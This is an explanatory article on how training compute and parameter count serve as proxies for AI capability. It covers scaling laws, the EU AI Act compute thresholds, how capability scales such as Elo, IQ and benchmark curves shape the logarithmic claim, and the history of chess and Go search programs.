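# Compute and Parameter Count as Measures of AI Capability

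## What it means to use compute or parameter count as a measure of capability

Compute and parameter count are two measures of the size of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a computation uses. Parameter count is the number of adjustable values in a model. These values are set during training, and the finished model applies them to its inputs. Neither quantity measures capability directly, but researchers, forecasters and regulators use both as proxies for it. They do so because larger systems in many families play games better or predict text more accurately, and because size is often easier to establish than capability.

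A common claim in AI forecasting is that capability grows roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute yields about the same gain.

### The claim and its earlier forms

The best-known recent version comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He said the chief resources are training compute, data and inference compute, which is the operations a finished system uses to produce an answer. He added that the scaling laws behind the claim, which are fitted formulas relating performance to parameters, data or compute, hold over many orders of magnitude.

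Taken literally, Altman's claim is that intelligence rises linearly with the logarithm of resources: intelligence = a + b × log₁₀(resources). Going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations then adds the same amount, b, as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, though the second step takes a hundred times as much compute. Steady progress therefore requires exponentially growing resources. Altman accepts this and argues that the economic value of each further step grows fast enough to justify the expense. However, he gives no unit for intelligence, and whether the relationship is linear depends partly on the scale chosen for capability. His list of resources includes parameter count only indirectly, through training compute.

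He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, which complicates his first observation. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips rather than from using less compute. But to the extent that it comes from better methods, the same resources produce more intelligence each year, and the constant a in the formula rises. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data, expressed as the compute that an older method would need for the same result.

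The use of compute as a measure of AI capability predates language models. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get access to faster hardware. He measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and used the retina to estimate how much human-level performance would require. The human retina seems to detect about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. He predicted from the falling price of computers that machines this powerful would become cheap in the 2020s.

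Moravec's historical evidence was that the computing power available to individual AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, which he attributed to shrinking budgets shared among more groups. After 1990 it doubled yearly, and programs began to read print and recognise speech. The timing suggests that computing power drove the progress, but methods changed over the same years. Moravec describes how programs that learned from examples displaced hand-built ones as computers grew more powerful, so the history alone cannot separate the effect of computing power from the effect of new methods.

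Moravec also rated brains and machines by memory, an early measure similar to parameter count. He estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, assuming one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses. That gave the brain one megabyte for each MIPS, about the ratio he found in ordinary computers. If that ratio always held, speed and memory would rank systems identically.

Some people still hold the claim in this broad form. Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, called it the "Compute Theory of Everything" in a December 2025 essay and traced it to a paper that Moravec wrote in 1976. *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes the essay and argues that compute is necessary but not sufficient, since large language models are a limited architecture. This is an objection to the idea that compute alone produces intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether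 compute is a good proxy for capability among systems that share that architecture.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whom Altman thanked for reviewing a draft of his essay, had already confined the claim to such systems. In a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, he compared compute to money. Dollars measure wealth imperfectly, and comparisons across countries or centuries are hard, but within one place and time the person with more dollars is generally wealthier. He argued that operations are similarly the "local" unit of intelligence for language models and can be used to rank models that share an architecture and are trained according to the best current practice. He did not propose a universal scale for comparing humans, elephants and GPT-4.

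Barak's version assumes that nearly all training compute goes into pre-training. Developers first pre-train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it to follow instructions or converse, and in 2023 he put the share of pre-training above 99.9 percent. He granted that fine-tuning makes models much more useful, enough for small, well-tuned models to compete fairly well with models that have ten times the parameters, but held that the intelligence comes from pre-training. The assumption has since weakened. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on the stages after pre-training. Barak himself counts a change of training paradigm as a reason to recalibrate the unit.

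### Units and definitions

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Compute is a total, whereas Moravec's MIPS is a speed. Multiplying speed by time gives the total, so a slow machine that runs for a month can use more compute than a fast one that runs for an hour. Training compute is the compute used to fit a model's parameters. Inference compute is all the compute a finished system uses to produce an answer or a move, including search through possible moves and long written reasoning. Log compute is the logarithm of either training or inference compute.

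Parameter count also depends on a convention for what to count. A dense model uses every parameter to process each token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model is sparse, meaning that it contains many subnetworks and sends each token through only a few of them. Its size can therefore be given as total parameters, which are all those stored, or active parameters, which are those used for each token. Researchers count differently even for dense models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. Models of different depths then fell close to a single trend, whereas including those parameters made performance seem to depend strongly on the number of layers as well as on size.

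Capability is often measured on one of two scales. The first is loss, a language model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 0.69 if the probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth.

In games, the difference between two players' Elo ratings determines their expected scores. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of 0.91, and a 200-point lead means an expected score of 0.76. The rating is based on a quantity called playing strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them (the Bradley-Terry model). Elo is 400 times the base-10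 logarithm of playing strength, plus a constant that sets the zero point.

### How parameters enter compute

For a dense transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, training compute follows closely from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derived the 6 by counting operations. When the model processes a token, each parameter multiplies one number, and the model adds the product to a running sum. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, therefore takes 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters to reduce the error, takes about twice as many, 4 per parameter, because the computer must calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the inputs of each layer. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token.

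For example, the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI describe a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Using the formula, its training compute is 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the figure in the guidelines.

The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a difference of about 6 percent. For a mixture-of-experts model, N must be the number of active parameters. If a model stores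 100 billion parameters but uses 10 billion for each token, training it on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would overstate this tenfold.

Using a finished model requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A 3.8-billion-parameter model uses about 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP to generate an answer of 1,000 tokens, and a hundred times as much if it first generates 99,000 tokens of reasoning. Its parameter count and training compute are the same in both cases.

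Because parameter count (N) is a factor in training compute (C), the two often rise together. If developers always raise data in proportion to parameters, tenfold more parameters mean a hundredfold more training compute, and log C is twice log N plus a constant. A straight line relating capability to log N will then fit equally well with log C. Researchers can tell which is the better proxy only when models of equal size train on different amounts of data, when some models are sparse, or when systems use different amounts of inference compute.

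The Commission's guidelines also describe a language model with 1 billion parameters whose training took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, a common type of AI processor, and used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It has fewer parameters than the 3.8-billion-parameter model but used almost nine times as much training compute. The case is extreme, since the formula implies a training set of more than 100 trillion tokens, but the two measures can also rank models in opposite orders by smaller margins whenever developers train small models for a long time.

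### When one proxy tracks capability better

The least demanding requirement for a proxy is that it rank systems in the right order of capability. One can test this by counting, across all pairs of systems, how often the one with the higher value also performs better. Using the logarithm of compute instead of compute itself doesn't change the result, since both rank systems in the same order.

A better proxy should also explain more of the variation in capability, meaning that systems lie closer to the fitted line or curve. The logarithm matters here because Altman's claim concerns the size of the gains as well as their order. A proxy could rank every system correctly even if the gain from each tenfold increase shrank toward zero.

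A proxy can fit known systems closely by accident, so it should also predict systems that were not used in the fit, preferably larger or later ones. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak claim, that loss falls with compute along a definite curve, from a strong claim, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. A flattening of the curve would refute the weak claim, but they argue that nothing could refute the strong one unless its supporters say in advance which abilities will appear and when. They also doubt that present tests measure cognitive abilities validly. Their objection applies to Altman's sentence as long as "intelligence" has no agreed test, but a forecast of scores on named tests from a stated amount of compute can be refuted.

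Finally, the relation should hold on many tasks. Erben and colleagues judge that compute correlates weakly with performance aggregated over many tasks. They think the correlation is strong enough to allow predictions on existing benchmarks, but not to predict performance on individual tasks reliably. Averaging can hide large errors in both directions, so a proxy that predicts a broad index well may be of little use for judging a particular skill.

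### Why forecasters and regulators want to know in advance

Direct tests of capability require an existing system. A forecaster cannot test a model that developers will train in three years, but can estimate how much compute they will be able to afford, as Moravec did with the price of MIPS. Regulators also need a measure they can use in advance, because some harms may be severe or irreversible once a model is in use. Erben and colleagues argue that training compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it at the planning stage and outsiders can check it roughly from the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed achieved. These estimates usually agree with those from 6ND to within a factor of two, or about 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Developers also know parameter counts in advance, but may treat them as trade secrets.

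European Union law uses training compute as a proxy for capability. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, consolidated text of 27 July 2026). The presumption classifies the model as having "systemic risk", which requires its provider to evaluate it, mitigate risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules, with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

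A lower threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets it at 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text, and describes this as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. By the 6ND formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, and one with ten billion parameters would need about 1.7 trillion. The guidelines also apply a compute threshold to modified models. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

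Parameter count has a smaller role in the Act than training compute. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* notes that it is one of the criteria the Commission may use to designate a systemic-risk model, along with dataset size and training compute. Article 51 bases no presumption on parameter count.

The 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023 and is disputed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it, despite calls from experts and governments to do so. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Better algorithms, however, reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a regulator who wants to catch every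 model at that level would have to lower the threshold.

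## Theory: how the choice of capability scale produces the logarithm

For the same systems, capability can rise in a straight line with log compute on one scale and along a curve on another, even when both scales rank the systems in the same order. Elo game ratings are the simplest example, because their definition contains a logarithm.

### Elo and playing strength

If γ is a player's strength, its Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀(γ) plus a constant, and its expected score is its share of the two players' combined strength. Suppose that a program gains c Elo points each time its compute C grows tenfold:

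Elo = a + c × log₁₀(C)

Dividing by 400 and raising 10 to the power of each side gives

γ = constant × C^(c/400)

Elo therefore rises linearly with log compute exactly when strength rises as a power of compute, with exponent c/400. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, note that researchers sometimes missed power laws in game programs because they plotted Elo, which turns power laws into logarithms.

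Take a gain of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, a figure from the historical record of game programs. The exponent is 242/400 = 0.605. A program with ten times its opponent's compute is 10^0.605 ≈ 4.0 times as strong, so its expected score is 4.0/5.0, or about 80 percent. Further tenfold increases against the same opponent give these results:

| Compute relative to opponent | Elo lead | Strength relative to opponent | Expected score |
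|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 242 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 484 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 | 0.985 |
| 10,000 | 968 | 263 | 0.996 |

All of these columns describe the same program playing the same games. Each step adds 242 Elo points, but the gain in strength grows from 3 in the first step to almost 200 in the last, while the gain in expected score shrinks from 0.30 to 0.01.

The result also depends on how one counts compute. Strength grows by more with each tenfold increase in compute but by less with each added operation, since ten times the compute gives only four times the strength. Returns per operation would grow only if the exponent were above 1. This can happen, since Neumann and Gros calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from another researcher's results for small versions of the board game Hex.

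*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains that Elo uses a logarithmic rating so that a given lead means the same odds at every level. The rules of a game don't require this choice, but the model behind the rating makes testable predictions. If A beats B with odds of 4 to 1 and B beats C with the same odds, A should beat C with odds of 16 to 1. Chess ratings moved from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. The logistic model fails for games in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

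### Test scores and ability

Psychologists who design tests use nearly the same mathematics. In item-response theory, the chance that a person answers a question correctly depends on the person's ability θ and the question's difficulty b. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

As Lewis observes, this is the Elo formula in different units, with the question in place of the opponent. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e (about 2.72) and corresponds to 174 Elo points.

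Now suppose that an AI system's chance of answering each question follows a logistic curve (a symmetrical S-shape) in log compute:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀C − m)))

Here m is the log compute at which the system has an even chance of success, and k sets the steepness of the curve. If k is the same for every question, setting θ = k × log₁₀(C) and b = k × m turns this into the Rasch model, so ability is linear in log compute. If the success rate on a question rises from 10 to 90 percent over one order of magnitude of compute, the odds go from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase, and k is about 4.4. The odds of success rise as a power of compute, as a game program's odds of winning do.

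If the questions differ in slope, a version of the model that gives each question its own slope still produces an ability score linear in log compute. But a unit of ability then changes the odds of a correct answer by different amounts on different questions, so the scale no longer has a simple meaning.

The argument works only if the curves are logistic in log compute, so its premise already contains the logarithm in its conclusion. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this premise in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 5,000 existing and 2,000 new data points to estimate the highest benchmark scores that models typically reach at a given pre-training compute, and fitted S-shaped curves in log FLOP. They chose that family of curves in advance, so their results support it as a useful description but don't rule out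 others.

Other curves can fit just as well. The research organisation Epoch AI uses an item-response model to combine many benchmarks into one capability index. Its logistic curve makes the step from 50 to 88 percent on a benchmark twice as large as the step from 27 to 50 percent. According to Lewis, Epoch also tried a straight line cut off at the top and bottom, and the two versions explained almost the same share of the variation in scores (R² of 0.864 and 0.868). The choice of curve can change the relative size of two gains even when the models' answers stay the same. Lewis grants that it hardly alters the broad trend. He objects more strongly to the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, without which the data establish only the order of the models.

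### Loss, errors and task length

Language-model loss follows another pattern. A common formula is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

More compute cannot reduce the loss below E, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, the reducible loss, falls as a power of compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates from one well-known fit that halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute. The exponent α is therefore about 0.15, and each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the remaining reducible loss.

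If the reducible loss starts at 1.0, successive tenfold increases lower it to 0.70, 0.49 and 0.35, so the improvement shrinks each time. The negative logarithm of the reducible loss rises by the same amount at each step, while the reciprocal of the reducible loss rises by more each time, to 1.4, 2.0 and 2.9. As with the game program, one set of predictions can show shrinking, steady or growing returns, depending on the scale.

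Fogelson and colleagues use this formula to explain why benchmark scores follow S-curves in log compute. Suppose an answer has T tokens, all of which must be right, and treat the tokens as independent. If L now stands for the reducible loss alone, the chance of getting one token right is about e^(−L), and the chance of getting them all right is

accuracy = e^(−LT) = e^(−A × T × C^(−α))

When accuracy is high, the error rate is close to LT, so the logarithm of 1/error is linear in log compute. Engineers measure this quantity in "nines" of reliability, where 90 percent is one nine and 99 percent is two. At 90 times the compute for each halving of the error rate, each additional nine takes about three million times as much compute.

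This curve is also S-shaped but not logistic. A 90-fold increase in compute raises accuracy from 1 to 10 percent at the bottom of the curve, and from 90 to about 95 percent near the top. In the units of the Rasch model, these are ability gains of 2.4 and 0.7. Ability becomes linear in log compute only once the system answers most questions correctly. This curve may be hard to distinguish from a logistic one in noisy data, but a logistic curve would mean that ability rises steadily with log compute at every level of accuracy.

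The same error rates show growing returns when capability is measured by task length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50 percent success rate. In a simple model, a task consists of independent steps and fails if any step fails. A system with a 1 percent error rate per step then has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5 percent raises this to 138, so a gain of half a percentage point in accuracy per step doubles the horizon. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, the horizon rises as a power of compute.

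Lewis doubts that the horizon measures capability in equal steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If each minute counted equally, that one update would be a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI. He argues that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so ability should be measured by the logarithm of the horizon. But someone who pays for labour by the hour may care about the horizon itself, and for that purpose raw minutes are the right scale.

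### Converting compute into IQ

Some supporters of the log claim translate it into IQ points by comparing the widths of two S-curves. On IQ tests based on item-response theory, a person's chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 10 to 90 percent over about 50 IQ points, though the range for individual questions is 25 to more than 70. Scores on AI benchmarks typically rise from 10 to 90 percent over about one order of magnitude of effective compute. Equating the two widths gives a rough guess of 50 IQ points per order of magnitude, with a range of 25 to 100. At 50 points, doubling effective compute adds about 15 IQ points, and going from IQ 100 to 1,000 takes 18 orders of magnitude.

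Critics object that benchmark makers choose questions that current models fail, and mix easy and hard ones so that the test stays useful for longer, so scores would follow much the same curve at any rate of progress. Supporters reply that the curves are symmetrical when plotted against log compute but lopsided when plotted against compute, which makes the log scale the simplest description. This is a reasonable defence of the S-shape, but the 50-point figure comes from the width of the curve, which a benchmark maker can increase by adding easier and harder questions.

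Direct testing gives a figure below the bottom of the range. On an IQ test with questions kept off the internet, the scores of leading models rose by about 15 to 20 points a year between early 2024 and 2026, while effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year. One possible explanation is that models find some questions much easier than people do and others much harder, so their progress is slower across the whole test than on any one question. If so, a single IQ score describes a model poorly.

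Developers often train small models to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation, and some of these small models seem much closer in capability to the larger model than the conversion implies. Supporters answer that distillation gives the small model more information per training example, which breaks the usual relation between size and compute. The conversion would then apply only to models with the same training recipe, which is close to the limit that Barak put on his use of compute as a "local" unit.

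IQ is also an odd scale to extrapolate. Lewis explains that traditional tests rank people and then fit the ranks to a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The intervals between scores are therefore equal by definition. A score of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the mean, and there are no people at that level to rank.

### Diminishing returns and their interpretation

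The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that these curves show how badly AI scales. OpenAI's charts for its reasoning model o1 show accuracy on competition mathematics rising in nearly straight lines, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain requires multiplying the compute. Computer scientists generally treat exponential growth in resource use for linear gains as a sign that a problem is intractable, at least for the method in use. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each clearly better than their predecessors, but each used about 70 times as much training compute. Ord adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a constant factor each year without changing the curve's shape.

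He finds the same weakness in the loss curves of Kaplan and colleagues, where cutting loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute. If accuracy means the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The number of parameters required grows as about the 13th power, and the amount of data as about the 11th.

The arithmetic is right, but Ord's test of tractability can give different results for the same program depending on the capability scale. For the program that gains 242 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, the compute required grows exponentially with the Elo rating, which is intractable by the usual standard. But it grows only as the 1.65th power of playing strength (1/0.605 = 1.65), which is quite manageable by that standard.

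The millionfold figure also applies to total loss, including any part due to the unpredictability of text. The 90-fold figure from Fogelson and colleagues applies only to the part that training can remove, and it comes from a different fit. Ord thinks DeepMind's later Chinchilla experiments make matters worse, because loss flattens even on a plot with two logarithmic axes. A power law that approaches a floor would flatten this way. If the floor is a property of language, the flattening doesn't by itself mean that the model's remaining errors have become harder to remove.

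The term "diminishing returns" is also disputed. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short blog post, reserves it for results worse than the known power laws predict, so a model that lands exactly on the expected curve shows no diminishing returns, however expensive it was. Ord applies the term to the expected curve itself. Both usages are coherent, but forecasters need the blog post's definition to discuss whether a trend will continue, while investors need Ord's to decide whether to pay for the next step.

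The shape of the loss curve is only part of an investor's calculation. Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that compute in a scaling law is an abstract quantity of work. The practical burden of progress therefore depends on both the exponent and how efficiently physical resources supply that work. The value of the output also matters. Ord accepts that real-world benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures, and that leading companies may have scaled up for this reason.

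Ord was more sceptical when a commenter raised OpenAI's version of this argument in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), by Tremlett and Ord. OpenAI had published charts in which its compute and its revenue both roughly tripled each year. Ord replied that if compute caused the revenue, revenue would have to rise almost exactly in proportion to compute. He thought this implausible because revenue depends on customers, prices and competition. He thought it more likely that revenue determines how much compute the company can afford. The two charts alone do not show the direction of causation.

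Value can also rise sharply at a threshold. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives the example of a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem when a $100 query cannot. A logarithmic gain in accuracy would then be worth far more than its size suggests, though the post leaves open whether such thresholds are common.

### Whether usefulness is logarithmic

One can measure capability without test scores by counting how many small models would do the work of a larger one. Suppose one model with twice the parameters is as useful as k models of the original size. If developers double the training data along with the parameters, the larger model takes four times as much compute to train. If k = 4, usefulness grows in proportion to training compute. Some critics of the log claim think k is usually above 4 where anyone can measure it, in which case usefulness grows faster than compute.

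Scientific output probably doesn't grow in proportion to the number of models, just as ten times as many researchers don't make ten times as many discoveries. Many economists might guess that output grows more like the square root of the number of researchers. With k = 4, scientific output would then rise as the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute would give ten times the output. Each additional operation would add less, but returns would diminish much more slowly than with a logarithm. Both k and the square root are guesses, but the argument shows that a logarithmic test score is compatible with usefulness that rises as a power of compute.

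Measures of usefulness also involve a choice of units. In semiconductors, each improvement of a fixed percentage takes more research than the last. If we count these improvements as equal steps, progress may look logarithmic in effort. If we instead measure the efficiency of the resulting chips, doubling the years of research can increase it more than tenfold.

### Which compute advantages last

The scale also determines whether a lead in compute produces a lasting lead in capability. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with a "meek" developer on a fixed budget. Better hardware and algorithms make effective compute grow exponentially for both, but it grows faster for the frontier developer. They call a metric meek if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero for any pair of growth rates, and mighty if it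 doesn't.

Every metric with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same maximum. Among metrics without a limit, and under a mild condition on their growth, a metric is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C). If compute grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. Two lines with different slopes keep moving apart, but their ratio approaches a constant, so the gap between their logarithms does too. Capability that is linear in log C grows faster than log(log C), so it is mighty.

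Suppose that two game programs start level with a fixed opponent and each gains 242 Elo per tenfold increase in effective compute. Suppose also that better algorithms triple effective compute for both developers each year, but only the frontier developer also quadruples its physical compute. Its effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, while the other's grows threefold. These rates are roughly based on estimates by Epoch AI, which Ord cites. The Elo gap widens by about 146 points a year. Against the fixed opponent, the gap in expected score is about 0.16 after one or two years, 0.03 after five and 0.001 after ten. In games between the two programs, however, the frontier developer's program has an expected score of 0.70 after one year and over 0.98 after five.

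Someone who only needs a program that beats the fixed opponent can soon use either one, but someone who needs to beat the other program will keep needing more compute. Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to export controls on chips. Restrictions delay a rival without stopping it if a capability matters only up to some threshold, but they can sustain a gap in a capability whose value has no upper limit. This result applies to the long run, since the gap on a meek metric can grow for years before it shrinks. It also requires the slower developer to keep benefiting from at least some progress in hardware or methods.

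Elo may have a ceiling. Neumann and Gros trained programs on the board games Connect Four and Pentago with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself. Elo rose linearly with log compute, then levelled off as the programs approached perfect play. In Connect Four, the largest networks came within ten Elo points of a perfect opponent. Extrapolating the earlier line would have predicted a lead that the rules of the game made impossible.

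### What is empirical and what is convention

A suitable choice of capability scale turns any smooth rise of capability with compute into a straight line against log compute. One such scale labels each level of performance with the logarithm of the compute that first reached it. Effective compute works almost like this, so plotting its logarithm as a measure of capability would provide little evidence about whether intelligence is logarithmic in compute.

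The claim that capability rises with the logarithm of compute can be tested once the capability scale is defined independently of compute. Elo ratings can be estimated from game results, and ability scores from patterns of right and wrong answers if the item-response model fits. Data can then show whether the relation with log compute is straight, how steep it is and where it ends. The figure of 242 Elo per tenfold increase and the plateau in Connect Four are both measurements. Treating equal multiples of the odds as equal amounts of capability is a convention, and on a test, so is the shape of the curve that converts scores into ability.

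Even a well-founded scale measures only what its data cover. Lewis points out that a model with 1,000-to-1 odds of outscoring another in coding contests is not necessarily a thousand times better at coding. Two reasonable measures also don't always improve together. Neumann and Gros found that their networks' errors on positions with known solutions poorly predicted how playing performance scaled.

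The same algebra applies to parameter count. In the Connect Four and Pentago experiments, strength rose as the 0.55 power of compute with the best network size for each compute budget, and as about the 0.88 power of parameters when training length was not a constraint. These exponents give about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute and 350 per tenfold increase in parameters. The best network size grew as about the 0.62 power of compute. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore went with a roughly fortyfold increase in compute, so the larger Elo gain doesn't make parameters the better proxy.

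## Historical record: computing power in chess and Go programs

Chess and Go provide the longest record of how capability has grown with compute. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings and computing speeds for chess programs since 1957 and Go programs since 1990. A tenfold increase in speed was associated with a gain of about 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Most of the chess programs chose moves by searching ahead, which could explain why Elo rose with the logarithm of compute.

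### How a program searches

A chess program generates every legal move from the current position. For each move it generates the opponent's legal replies, then its own answers to those replies, and so on to a chosen depth. A ply is one move by one player, and the branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position. Chess has a branching factor of about 35, so there are about 1,225 sequences of two plies and about 1.5 million of four.

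A program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it stops at a chosen depth and applies an evaluation function, which scores a position without searching further. It then passes the scores back up the tree by a procedure called minimax. A position where the program must move gets the highest score among the positions that follow it, while a position where the opponent must move gets the lowest, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Once the scores reach the top of the tree, the program plays the move with the highest score.

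Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move as a full search while examining fewer positions. Suppose the program has calculated that move A guarantees it an advantage of one pawn. It then examines move B and finds that one of the opponent's replies would leave the program three pawns down. That reply already makes B worse than A, so the program skips the other replies to B and goes on to move C.

The saving depends on the order in which the program considers moves. If it always looks at the best move first, a single good reply is enough to reject each of the inferior moves. The program then has to examine every move at one ply but only one move at the next. Two extra plies multiply the work by about 35 instead of 35², so each ply multiplies it by √35 on average. The branching factor of Go is about 250, which makes each ply much more expensive:

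| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Branching factor | 35 | 250 |
| Work per extra ply with perfect ordering | × 5.9 | × 15.8 |
| Extra plies from 10 times the compute | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Extra plies from a million times the compute | 7.8 | 5.0 |

Search depth therefore rises linearly with log compute, at a rate that depends on the branching factor. If every extra ply adds the same number of Elo points, Elo also rises linearly with log compute. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, each extra ply in chess would add about 187 points. But the tenth ply need not add as many points as the fifth, so only game results can show whether the relationship between Elo and log compute is linear.

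No program orders its moves perfectly, since that would require already knowing the best ones. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how Stockfish, a leading chess program, gets close. Stockfish uses a shallow search to order the moves for a deeper one, and it stores its results in case the same position arises by another route. It also cuts short its search of moves that look unpromising, which is riskier than alpha-beta pruning because one of these moves sometimes turns out to be the best.

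These methods can reduce the computation per ply far below the textbook figure. Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*, found that Stockfish examined an average of 137 positions at depth three, 214 at depth four and 338 at depth five. Each additional ply multiplied the number of positions by only about 1.6. Alpha-beta pruning alone, with perfect move ordering and 35 moves per position, would need to examine about 44,000 positions at depth five. These searches are very shallow, and Stockfish's nominal depth of five doesn't mean it examined every plausible five-ply line. Still, the depth a program can reach with a given amount of compute depends heavily on its search algorithm.

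### Evaluation in chess and Go

A deeper search helps only if the evaluation function gives sensible scores. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces works tolerably well and takes little computation. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual values to an 18th-century Italian school, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

Tang and colleagues also measured how much removing a piece changed Stockfish's evaluation in positions from grandmaster games. A small neural network given only the piece's type, colour and square predicted the change with an average error of about 0.8 pawns. The error fell to about 0.7 when a larger network also received the whole board. Fixed piece values can be badly wrong in particular positions, but they contain much of the information a program needs.

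Counting pieces is misleading in the middle of an exchange. If a queen has just taken a defended pawn, the count shows a gain of one pawn even though the opponent will take the queen on the next move. Chess programs therefore keep searching captures until the position is quiet before counting. By comparing the counts at the end of different sequences, a program can find one that wins a piece.

Go has no equivalent to counting material in chess. All stones are alike, and the players compete to surround territory, whose ownership can remain open until late in the game. A group of stones may look safe and still be lost because of a stone on the other side of the board. In a ladder, for instance, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and a single stone in its path can decide whether the group escapes. The chase can last dozens of plies, so searching five plies deeper may not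 reveal the result. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

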